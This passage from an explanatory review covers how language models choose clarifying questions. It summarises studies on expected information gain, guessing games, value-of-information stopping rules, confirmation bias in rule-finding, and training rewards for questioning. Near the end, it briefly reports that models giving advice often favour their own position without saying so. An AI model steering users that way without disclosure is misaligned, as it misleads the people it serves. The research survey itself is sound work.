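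Choosing the question with the highest EIG at each turn is a greedy strategy, with the weaknesses described earlier. Discarding every intent that doesn't fit the answer is risky because one mistaken reply can permanently remove the right one. If the algorithm lowers the weight of those intents instead, the right one can recover. The model can also fail to discard enough candidates. GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after being told that a mystery person was male.

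Finally, a system that stops asking questions once it is confident enough needs a confidence threshold suited to the task. Dong and colleagues found that the best threshold changed with the penalty for asking a question.

### How BED-LLM builds its beliefs

BED-LLM, built by Choudhury and colleagues, focuses mainly on the list of hypotheses, the things the user might have in mind. In Twenty Questions, it aims for at least 15. It asks the model for a varied set in a single list, so that the model can avoid repeating earlier entries. The system then checks each hypothesis against all the user's earlier answers, and rejects it if the model assigns any of those answers a probability below 0.2 under that hypothesis. It keeps the remaining hypotheses for the next turn and asks for more if the list is too short.

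BED-LLM gives all the remaining hypotheses equal weight, because the model's own probabilities are concentrated on too few of them. This avoids overconfidence, but it also discards any useful information in those probabilities about which hypotheses are more likely. With the original probabilities for the spreadsheet, "Is it duplicates?" yields 1 bit of information and "Is it duplicates or formatting?" yields 0.81. With equal weights, the first question yields 0.81 bits and the second yields 1, so the system would ask the second.

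Equal weights also limit what the user can learn from the question, which reflects the readings on the system's list but not the probability the model assigns to each one. A user asked "Is it duplicates or formatting?" would be mistaken to infer that the model gave these two the highest probabilities.

To get candidate questions, BED-LLM shows the model the list of hypotheses and asks for 15 questions that divide the list roughly evenly. It then predicts the answer to each question under each hypothesis, without showing the model the earlier conversation. Leaving the conversation out gave a higher success rate than including it in 13 of 15 comparisons.

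### Whether even splits are enough

Choudhury and colleagues tested the system on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. They used six models, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. They gave the questioner only the category and allowed it 20 questions. A separate copy of the same model received the target and answered without access to the questioner's reasoning.

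One of the alternatives, Split, picks the question that divides the list of hypotheses most evenly. It produces questions and filters hypotheses the same way BED-LLM does, but assumes that each hypothesis implies one definite answer to every question. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks | 36% | 28% | 27% |
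| Model reasons before asking | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Most even split | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Full EIG | 86% | 74% | 52% |

Across all three categories, the average rises from 30% for simply asking to 55% for the even split and 71% for full EIG. Full EIG beat the even split in all 18 combinations of model and category, by 7 to 28 percentage points. With 100 games per combination, luck could explain a single 7-point lead, but almost certainly not a lead in all 18.

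Another version used the same predicted answers as full EIG but scored each question only by how unpredictable its answer was, without subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the target were known. It averaged 58%, close to the even split's 55%, so nearly all of full EIG's advantage comes from avoiding questions whose answers would be unclear even to someone who knew the target. The subtraction added about 20 points for celebrities and 10 for the other categories, perhaps because many questions about a person's life have no well-known answer.

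The full EIG calculation needs no extra calls to the model because it reuses existing predictions. For the 100 animals, Qwen2.5-72B took 2 hours 29 minutes with full EIG and 2 hours 31 minutes with even splits. It took 26 minutes when it simply asked questions without either method, so most of the extra time goes into producing and checking the hypotheses.

The extra computation seems necessary for these models. Without the check against earlier answers, the average success rate fell to 27%, below that of a model that simply asked questions. When the researchers kept the checked hypotheses and the candidate questions but let the model judge which question was most informative, the average was 39%. Measuring uncertainty about the hypotheses directly, instead of through the answers, gave 42% and took over 41 hours for the animals.

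Full EIG kept its advantage when a different model answered the questions. In longer games of up to 50 questions with Qwen2.5-72B, it stayed ahead throughout, though the other methods gradually caught up on the easier targets.

### Finding out what someone likes

Guessing an animal is easier to score than understanding a user, because most questions about animals have clear answers. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tested BED-LLM on film recommendations, where each hypothesis is a paragraph describing someone's taste. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 200 such profiles from real people's film ratings, and a model then role-played each person.

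The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option. After each answer, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions. The difference was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families.

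Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer did no better than simply asking. Tastes are vague enough that many questions divide people without revealing much about which films they like. The even-split rule therefore seems least reliable for questions about preferences, which assistants often need to clarify.

### Whether newer models need the extra steps

BED-LLM's strict checking is based on the assumption that models update their beliefs badly. Filbry and colleagues tested this assumption with newer models, using 40 animals in Twenty Questions and an invented science task in which a model had to identify a protein from up to six experiments. For the science task, the researchers could calculate the exact correct probabilities with Bayes' rule.

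Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a system that applied Bayes' rule exactly did. Reasoning greatly reduced the gap for the three models that supported it. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals and matched the exact system on a simple version of the protein task. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to write and run its own code to match the exact system.

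Filbry and colleagues conclude that controls like BED-LLM's "may no longer be necessary" for modern reasoning models, which can reach comparable results by updating their own beliefs. This conclusion is about how a system tracks evidence, so an assistant could let the model update the probabilities and still calculate EIG to choose the question.

### Using complete solutions as hypotheses

When a user asks for a piece of work, an algorithm can treat finished versions of it as the possible intents. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) give the example "Write a function to search for an item in a list." Their model writes several programs that fit the request. One reports whether the item is in the list, two give its position, and one gives every position where it appears.

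The system then proposes questions, works out which answer each program implies and counts how many programs match each answer. "Should it return the item's position or just say whether it's there?" splits the four programs three to one, which gives 0.81 bits of information. "What should happen if the item is missing?" gives 2 bits because all four programs differ: one returns "false", one returns nothing, one stops with an error and one returns an empty list. The system can find this question by comparing the programs, even if the user has never thought about missing items.

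A question with more possible answers can yield more information, but it also makes more work for the user. At the extreme, an assistant could list every program and ask the user to choose, but the user would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with a few answers that divide the solutions into groups of similar size, and they subtract the expected effort of answering from each question's EIG.

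The method uses the even-split rule explained earlier, so it treats all the solutions as equally likely and the user's answers as truthful. The equal weights are deliberate, because a model trained on many people's preferences may favour the typical solution, which would serve an unusual user badly. The researchers acknowledge that people may answer wrongly or not know the answer, but leave this out for simplicity.

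In tests on Twenty Questions and code generation, this method worked better than having the model reason only about which question to ask. Choudhury and colleagues classify it as a version of the even-split method, so it should have the same trouble with unclear answers. Unclear answers may matter less for code generation, since running a program usually gives a definite result.

Code raises another problem, because two programs can look different but do the same thing. If a system treats them as separate hypotheses, it may ask a question that distinguishes them even though the user wouldn't notice any difference. Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about what the code produces instead of about the code itself.

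### Making use of the answer

A good question helps only if the assistant acts well on the answer. In the Battleship game that Grand and colleagues used, a captain searches for hidden ships on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a yes/no question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. A partner who can see the ships answers the questions. The researchers recorded 126 games among 42 people, then had three models play captain on the same 18 boards. GPT-5 answered the models' questions, and each method played 54 games.

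The system turns each candidate question into a short program and runs it on a sample of possible boards, so it doesn't rely on the model to guess the answers. It assumes that 10% of the partner's answers are wrong, which means no question can provide more than 0.53 bits of information. It gives less weight to boards that conflict with an answer but keeps them in the sample.

Choosing the best of up to ten candidate questions raised the average EIG by up to 0.227 bits per question and brought it to as much as 94% of the limit. It also cut the share of questions that could reveal nothing new from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

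Yet these better questions raised the two models' game scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with deductions for missed ships and wasted shots. Scores rose much more when the system also calculated where to fire and whether to fire or ask.

| Captain | Model alone | With all three calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | Not tested because of the cost |

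With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o each beat human captains in about 82% of comparisons on the same board, and beat GPT-5 alone in 67%. Without the calculations, Llama-4-Scout beat the humans only 8% of the time. Llama-4-Scout with the calculations cost about 1% as much to run as GPT-5.

People and GPT-5 asked about 8 questions per game, compared with 14 or 15 for the weaker models alone. They saved some questions for later in the game, while Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. People rarely asked a question that couldn't reveal anything, but they didn't generally ask the most informative one.

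GPT-5 didn't play significantly better when the system chose its questions or its shots. The model may already do something similar in its own reasoning, in which case newer models may gain less from such systems than the older ones did.

The two older models also improved in *Guess Who?*, a game in which players identify a character by asking about features such as hair and clothing. With calculated questions and guesses, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%.

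### Avoiding very long conversations

Cui and colleagues designed Game of Thought to shorten the longest conversation instead of the average one. The model proposes three questions and sorts the remaining items by the answers to each question, then repeats this for the next two turns. The system then picks one of the questions at random, using the probabilities that work best against the imagined opponent described earlier.

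Cui and colleagues compared it with Uncertainty of Thoughts, which looks equally far ahead but maximizes EIG assuming that every item is equally likely. The table shows how many questions GPT-4.1 needed for the hardest item in each set. Another model call supplied the answers, which the researchers assumed were correct. Some figures aren't whole numbers because they average several plays.

| Items | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Model simply asks |
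|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 128 mixed items | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

In a test on the diseases with Qwen 2.5 72B, the system with the extra protection needed about as many questions on average as the other system.

All the methods fell well short of perfect even splits, which would identify any of 128 items in seven questions. It is hard to find natural questions that divide the items in half. When prompted to split the items evenly, the model produced questions such as whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M. These questions divide a list neatly but can be awkward to answer, so the researchers told the model to avoid them.

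The researchers also tested unequal stakes. GPT-5.2 rated each disease and car fault from 1 to 10 for severity and urgency, and they multiplied this rating by the number of questions needed. With GPT-4.1, Game of Thought's worst result was 78.3 for the diseases, compared with 110.0 for Uncertainty of Thoughts. For the car faults, the figures were 61.4 and 81.0.

Game of Thought makes no assumption about which items are common and chooses its questions partly at random, so they reveal little about what it expects. A user who knew this would have as little reason to infer anything from them as the students who knew that an interviewer's questions came from a fishbowl.

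### Putting a price on an interruption

Most of these systems would keep asking questions even if the remaining uncertainty no longer mattered. Two systems from 2026 use the value of information instead, and stop when no question is expected to help enough to justify asking it.

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending flights, and shopping online from vague requests. The researchers supplied the candidate questions, so the tests show how well the system decides whether to ask, but not whether it can think of good questions.

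The competing methods asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence. The researchers tried many settings for each and compared their system with the best one. Their system matched or beat that setting in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. It also took into account how much a correct answer was worth. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, and in an example of each, the system kept questioning the patient for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped.

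The table shows Gemini's scores on the animal and disease games combined, after the researchers subtracted the price of the questions.

| Price per question | Value-of-information system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The system had its largest lead, 1.36 points, when the penalty for asking a question was 0.05, but it lost at the two highest penalties. At 0.20, the best approach was never to ask. A system with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse than that on average, so this one probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes mattered most.

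*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) penalizes messages based on their length. In the main comparison, the assistant could write up to 100 words and the user up to 50 without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily until, at twice the limit, it equalled the value of a perfect answer. A short question therefore incurs no penalty, but one that calls for a long explanation may not be worth asking.

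The REVOIR system also accounts for what will happen if it acts on a wrong guess. If the user can easily correct the result, acting first may provide the same information as asking. An assistant that can undo its changes might therefore fix a spreadsheet's formatting and wait for the user's reaction, but ask before permanently deleting anything.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions from a set of 2,000, with a model playing the user. They compared it with a version that maximized EIG and another that kept asking until entropy had fallen far enough. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, all three were about equally accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini the other two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Much of the information those two gathered evidently made little difference to the answer.

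REVOIR did even better when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. In a test with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, allowing corrections lowered the total number of questions and corrections REVOIR needed, while every other method needed more.

The simulated users were a reasonable but imperfect substitute for people. Human annotators agreed with the simulated users about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic rating of answer quality in 41 of 57.

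REVOIR also worked for longer tasks. In a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it did about as well as that assistant and asked about one eleventh as many questions.

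## What language models ask unaided and after training

The systems in the previous section calculate which question to ask. Without one, a model has to come up with its own questions. In guessing games, models' own yes/no questions usually yielded well under 1 bit of information, the amount provided by a question that splits the possibilities evenly, though reasoning before asking often helped. Many models also mostly tested cases that fitted their current guess, which is a mistake only in some situations. Training has improved models' questions, but most of the evidence comes from simulated users. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.2-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are no longer the strongest available.

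### How many bits a model's own question yields

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had models identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities with up to 30 yes/no questions. One model answered the questions and another removed the cities that each answer ruled out, so the researchers could measure the fall in entropy. The questioner could see the remaining cities in some games and only the conversation in others. The researchers prompted the questioner to eliminate about half of the possibilities each time, so the models didn't have to discover that strategy themselves.

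| Questioner | Success, list visible | Bits per question | Success, no list | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

With the list visible, the best model gained 0.78 bits per question, as much as a 77–23 split would yield. It needed 7.1 questions on average, while by Gill and Wu's result the best possible strategy would need between 5.3 and 6.3. Without the list, the same model gained 0.42 bits per question, equivalent to roughly a 92–8 split. These equivalents assume that every question divides the cities in the same proportion, but a model probably mixes good questions with some that rule out no cities.

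The games without a list are closer to an assistant's situation, because a vague request doesn't come with a list of readings. Reasoning made the largest difference in these games. But poor questions don't fully explain the failures of Qwen3-8B without reasoning. By the end of an average game, it had gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify the city, yet it rarely named it. It may have failed to combine the answers, or taken too literally an instruction to avoid questions that reveal the target.

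Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions the reasoning models had considered and rejected. Without the list, Qwen3-30B considered about 7.6 questions per turn and chose the best of them 25% of the time, compared with about 13% for a random choice. The questions it chose yielded 0.43 bits on average, and the best ones would have yielded 0.88.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because "best" here means best for the city that happened to be the target. A question that singles out 2 of the 40 cities yields 4.32 bits if the answer is yes, but its EIG is only 0.29 bits. With the list visible, the best question, whether chosen or rejected, averaged 1.40 bits, more than any yes/no question can be expected to yield. Some apparent mistakes were therefore sensible but unlucky choices.

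### A habit of asking yes/no questions

A model that isn't limited to yes/no questions can gain more than 1 bit per answer, but it may still ask few open questions. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 questions to identify one of 858 everyday objects and let them ask anything except "What is the object?" Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 39.4% of games. Only 5.9% of its questions were open, such as "What material is it made of?"

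When the researchers required open questions, except for final guesses, its success rate rose to 97.4%, and its successful games took an average of 8.3 questions instead of 23.3. GPT-4o improved from 64.1% to 98.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 74.1% to 87.3%. Two of the researchers also played and succeeded 96.3% of the time, while two volunteers new to the game succeeded 88.8%.

Llama also tended to work through lists, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then in New York, then in Germany. A no to any of these questions rules out very little. Forbidding Llama from asking the same type of question twice in a row was enough to raise its success rate to 80.0%.

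To measure how informative the questions were, Hutson and colleagues had another model list the properties that each answer implied, such as "metal" or "found in kitchens", and calculated how much the answer changed the probabilities of these properties. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a 43% shorter game. A simpler measure, based on a database of common knowledge, was associated with a 19% reduction. Some objects may be easier, leading to both revealing answers and short games, so these figures don't prove that better questions caused all of the difference. The experiments that changed the rules are stronger evidence.

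Open questions may help less with real users. The model that answered the questions always had the object's identity and would describe it, whereas someone who writes "clean up this spreadsheet" may answer "What would you like cleaned up?" with "just make it neat".

### Narrowing the options isn't always enough

In *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight possible uses or behaviours of a hidden object, such as "pierce through" or "conduct heat". Only one applied. The model could ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before choosing an answer. The table shows some of the 15 models and several points of comparison, with the average number of questions in successful games.

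| Questioner | Success | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Method that knows the answer | 100% | 2.5 |
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 |
| Method that maximizes the fall in entropy | 51.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 |
| The same 20 questions every time | 24.8% | 20 |

Choosing among eight equally likely options takes 3 bits, so three ideal questions with reliable answers would be enough. The models' questions were useful for about five turns. The models kept asking after that, but the extra questions added almost nothing. Some of the people had the same difficulty and said they couldn't think of a question to separate the last two or three options.

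The entropy method beat every model while asking far fewer questions, but it was wrong almost half the time. It estimated probabilities from ten typical objects for each option and stopped when one option passed 90%. Since it often settled on the wrong option, its estimates for the options it chose must often have been too high. Its questions divided the options well under its prior, but that prior didn't fit the hidden object.

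The 100% result isn't a realistic target, because that method was given the option it had to confirm before it chose its questions. Poor questions also don't explain all of the models' failures. When Jiang and colleagues named the object outright in a set of 295 games, the models picked the right option only 55% to 76% of the time.

### Whether models test the guess they favour

A model with a guess can look for cases that fit the guess or cases that don't. Psychologists have studied this choice since 1960, when Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the underlying rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people assumed something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12. Those sets also fit the real rule, so Wason kept telling them yes.

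In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this task for eleven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In each of 80 games, the model alternated between stating a guess and testing three numbers, for up to 45 rounds. The researchers called a test confirming if its numbers fitted the model's current guess, and disconfirming if they didn't.

| Model | Disconfirming tests per 100 confirming tests | Games in which it found the rule |
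|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 50 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 14 | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 73% |

All eleven models ran more confirming than disconfirming tests. In Wason's study, 6 of 29 people were correct the first time they announced a rule. They had averaged 179 disconfirming tests per 100 confirming ones, compared with 24 for the others. Models that ran more disconfirming tests also tended to find the rule more often. But reasoning made Qwen3-32B more successful even though its share of disconfirming tests fell, so the ratio explains only part of a model's performance.

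*FALSIFYBENCH*, by Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), replaces the numbers with words. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, guess "vertebrates", and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. Among the models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests fitted the guess, and the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of games. Reasoning didn't help every small model, since GPT-5-Nano succeeded in only 12% of games.

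These rates affect what an observer could infer from a test. If a model without extended reasoning proposes three animals, it probably expects to hear that they fit. GPT-5.2-Chat more often proposed items that would not fit if its guess were right. The same test could therefore suggest opposite expectations, depending on which model chose it. Models may behave differently when they question users, because a user's wishes aren't a hidden rule and each question takes the user's time.

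### When a confirming test is the right choice

Klayman and Ha called a confirming test a "positive test". An example using rules from Jhaveri and colleagues shows when such a test is useful. Suppose the starting numbers are 79, 43 and 31, and the only possible rules are "all three are prime" and "at least one is prime".

If the rule is either "all three numbers are prime" or "at least one is prime", and the model guesses the first, testing 7, 5, 3 is useless because both rules predict a yes. Testing 8, 7, 4 shows which rule is right, because only the second allows it. This is a disconfirming test, since the numbers violate the guessed rule. If the model had guessed the second rule, the same numbers would be a confirming test, and a no would prove the guess wrong. Whether the test counts as confirming depends only on the model's guess, and if the two rules are equally likely, its EIG is 1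 bit either way.

| The guess, compared with the real rule | Tests that can prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | Only cases that don't fit the guess |
| Too broad | Only cases that fit the guess |
| Partly overlapping, or entirely different | Either kind |

The same applies to the spreadsheet. Suppose the assistant plans to delete only exact copies, but the user wants one row per customer. If it asks "Should I delete this exact copy?", the user will say yes every time. To find the mismatch, the assistant has to ask about a row it planned to keep, such as a second entry for the same customer with a different phone number. If the assistant instead plans to delete all repeat entries for a customer and the user wants only exact copies removed, it should ask about a row it planned to delete.

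A high rate of confirming tests is therefore an error only when guesses tend to be too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games to produce such guesses, and for nearly all the models, most tests involved one. Jhaveri and colleagues also note that their rules are generally broad. Both studies show that models often use a poor strategy for this kind of problem, but confirming tests would work better on a benchmark with narrow rules.

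A good testing strategy can't make up for a poor list of guesses. Some models in *FALSIFYBENCH* began to guess rules about spelling, such as "all the words start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost.

### Prompts that encourage disconfirming tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in opposites", the researchers told the model to choose a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. In the "dual goal" version, they asked for two rules, one for sets labelled DAX and one for sets labelled MED, where MED means every set that isn't DAX. The feedback was "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

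For the six models that used reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with opposites and 57% with the dual goal. For the five without reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with opposites but fell to 13% with the dual goal, so a model may need to reason to benefit from the more complicated task.

The researchers also trained models on tests produced with the "opposites" instruction, so that the models would no longer need it in the prompt. The trained models did better on new number rules and, to a smaller extent, in a game about which objects switch on a machine. The training also seemed to help them revise wrong answers in mathematics. Given five more attempts after a mistake, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original model.

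### Training a model on information gain

Training specifically for clarifying questions needs some way of telling good questions from bad ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much the exchange raises the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal:

R = (1/L) Σ log P(gⱼ | x, Q, A, g₁…gⱼ₋₁) − (1/L) Σ log P(gⱼ | x, g₁…gⱼ₋₁)

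Here x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. The true goal is written out as L tokens, g₁ to g_L, and the sums run over these tokens. The researchers give the model the text of the true goal, rather than asking it to guess the goal, and record the probability it assigns to each token with and without the question and answer.

During training, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15, which means that an exchange made each token of the true goal about 16% more probable on average. Not asking earns exactly zero, while an irrelevant exchange can earn less than zero by making the true goal less probable, so the reward favors not asking when the model has no useful question.

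If the reward were not divided by L and the model's probabilities were accurate, the average reward over many users and answers would equal the question's EIG, apart from the choice of unit. But the reward can be calculated only when the true goal is known, as it is in a simulation. The simulated user must also answer only what is asked. If it reveals the goal in reply to any question, a vague question earns as much reward as a good one.

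Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent that handled customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table compares different rewards with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| What the training rewarded | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 15.4% | 0 |
| No training | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Another model's rating of the question | 13.2% | 2.9 |
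| Probability of the true goal after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Rise in that probability | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Only the last reward led to better results than not asking. The reward based on the final probability doesn't subtract the probability before the question, so a question can score well just because the goal was already obvious.

The trained questioner raised the average completion rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and 0.3 extra steps in total. The gain is modest, partly because missing information wasn't the main obstacle. Even when given the user's full intent from the start, the Qwen3-8B agent completed only 18% of tasks. The airline test had just 50 tasks, so each task accounts for 2 percentage points, but the questioner helped all five agents.

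### Using information gain to choose training examples

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses information gain earlier, to choose which questions a model should learn to imitate. Five different models answer a request such as "Recommend some coffee shops", and the system groups answers with the same meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, their entropy is high and the request probably needs clarification. The system then writes several possible questions, simulates a reply to each and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces entropy the most.

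All five models may make the same assumption about an unclear request, so their agreement doesn't prove that the request is clear. *CLAIM* therefore also uses a reasoning model to judge whether anything essential is missing, and another model to resolve disagreements between the two methods. It scores each question on one simulated reply instead of an average over possible replies, so a question may win only because that reply happened to be favorable.

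Even so, choosing examples by information gain helped. In one test, 55.2% of the trained model's questions concerned the right missing detail, compared with 43.1% when the examples were chosen without information gain and 21.2% for Qwen3-8B without this training. A language model judged whether each question matched a single reference answer, so a different but equally useful question would have counted as wrong.

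After this imitation stage, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and learns from their scores. The scores measured agreement with the constructed examples, not information gain itself. This training raised the figure slightly, to 56.8%, but on a test of vague task instructions the same measure fell from 71.6% to 63.2%.

### Rebuilding a user's profile

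A model can also learn from questions whose answers are already known. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A language model orders the details from general to specific and writes a question for each. The system then removes the details one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each partial profile becomes a training example whose correct output is the question that would restore the next missing detail.

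The model learns to ask about genres when a user's profile is empty. Once the profile includes a taste for action films and historical epics, the model might ask about directors. Montazeralghaem and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter model this way led to more accurate reconstructions of users' profiles and taught it to move from general to specific questions.

This method trains the model to imitate examples, so its questions are only as good as the order of the questions in those examples. General questions often divide people more evenly than specific ones, but not always. If nearly everyone on a film site likes comedies, asking users whether they like comedies reveals little, even though the question is general.

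### Rewarding the final result

The most direct approach is to reward a model for what it produces after asking questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its description included.

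When allowed one question per hidden detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses about what a typical picture contains.

Some of the improvement came from longer exchanges. With the number of questions held equal, the trained models' questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer, so limiting the number of questions evidently doesn't limit how much the user has to read. When the models could decide how many questions to ask, the trained models' advantage was 45 to 58 percentage points, but it fell to 6 to 17 after a statistical adjustment for the number and length of questions and answers. The adjustment may remove too much of the advantage, since good questions naturally get more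 detailed answers.

The trained models also stopped asking questions too soon. When they could choose how many to ask, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one for each hidden detail. Training with simulated users who might lose patience showed no clear benefit, though Pranav M R and colleagues had expected it to teach a model to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient users and one question allowed per detail, a model trained this way recovered 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for one trained only on patient users.

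The improvement carried over to real people. In a study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely than the original model did, while asking fewer questions and taking less time.

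## Whether a model's wording shows what it expects

No published study appears to have compared the wording of a model's questions with the probabilities the model assigns to the answers, so the evidence is indirect. AI interviewers seem to ask few strongly leading questions. But models giving advice often favour their own position without saying so, and some coding assistants have instructions to mark one answer as recommended. For now, wording that favours one answer is weak evidence of what a model expects, and a model may still expect a particular answer when its wording is neutral.

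*DIPSY* (2026) comes close to the missing comparison. In its simulated psychiatric interviews, a model playing the doctor updates a list of possible diagnoses before each question. The model then receives this list in a separate prompt, with instructions to write a question, preferably one that distinguishes between the candidates. A researcher could use these lists to check whether questions lean towards the diagnoses on them. But a list doesn't show how probable each diagnosis is. The model also reads its list just before writing the question, so its wording may follow its stated beliefs more closely than an ordinary assistant's would.

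The number games that Jhaveri and colleagues used can't help, because a set of three numbers has no wording to examine.

### Leading questions from AI interviewers

Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, tested two AI systems that interviewed 70 workers about their use of AI. The researchers' own system, also named SparkMe, interviewed half of the workers, and an existing system, MimiTalk, interviewed the rest. They defined a leading question as one that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response".

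Another model scored each question from 1 (strongly leading) to 5 (entirely clean), and the researchers merged the top three scores into one, making 3 the highest possible score. SparkMe's questions averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk's 2.973. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's received a 1. Any question rated as leading scored at least one point below the maximum, so these averages imply that the model rated no more than about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's as leading at all.

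The true rate may be higher, because the scoring model could give a 1 only if there was also reason to doubt that the person's reply reflected their own experience. A leading question could therefore score better if the person resisted it. Five research experts who read 20 of the transcripts were somewhat less impressed. They rated how well each interviewer avoided its own assumptions on a five-point scale, where 3 meant occasional mildly leading wording and 4 meant such wording was rare. SparkMe averaged 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, though this difference could be due to chance. The experts also said that SparkMe sometimes asked long or heavily framed questions.

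The lowest-scoring questions don't clearly reveal what the interviewer expected. One SparkMe question began by calling it interesting that writing prompts had become an important skill for the worker, and another began by saying it was great that the worker's experiences had been positive. Both seem to comment on something the worker had already said. MimiTalk asked one worker, "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" This presupposes that the worker believes none are suitable, but the worker may have just said so.

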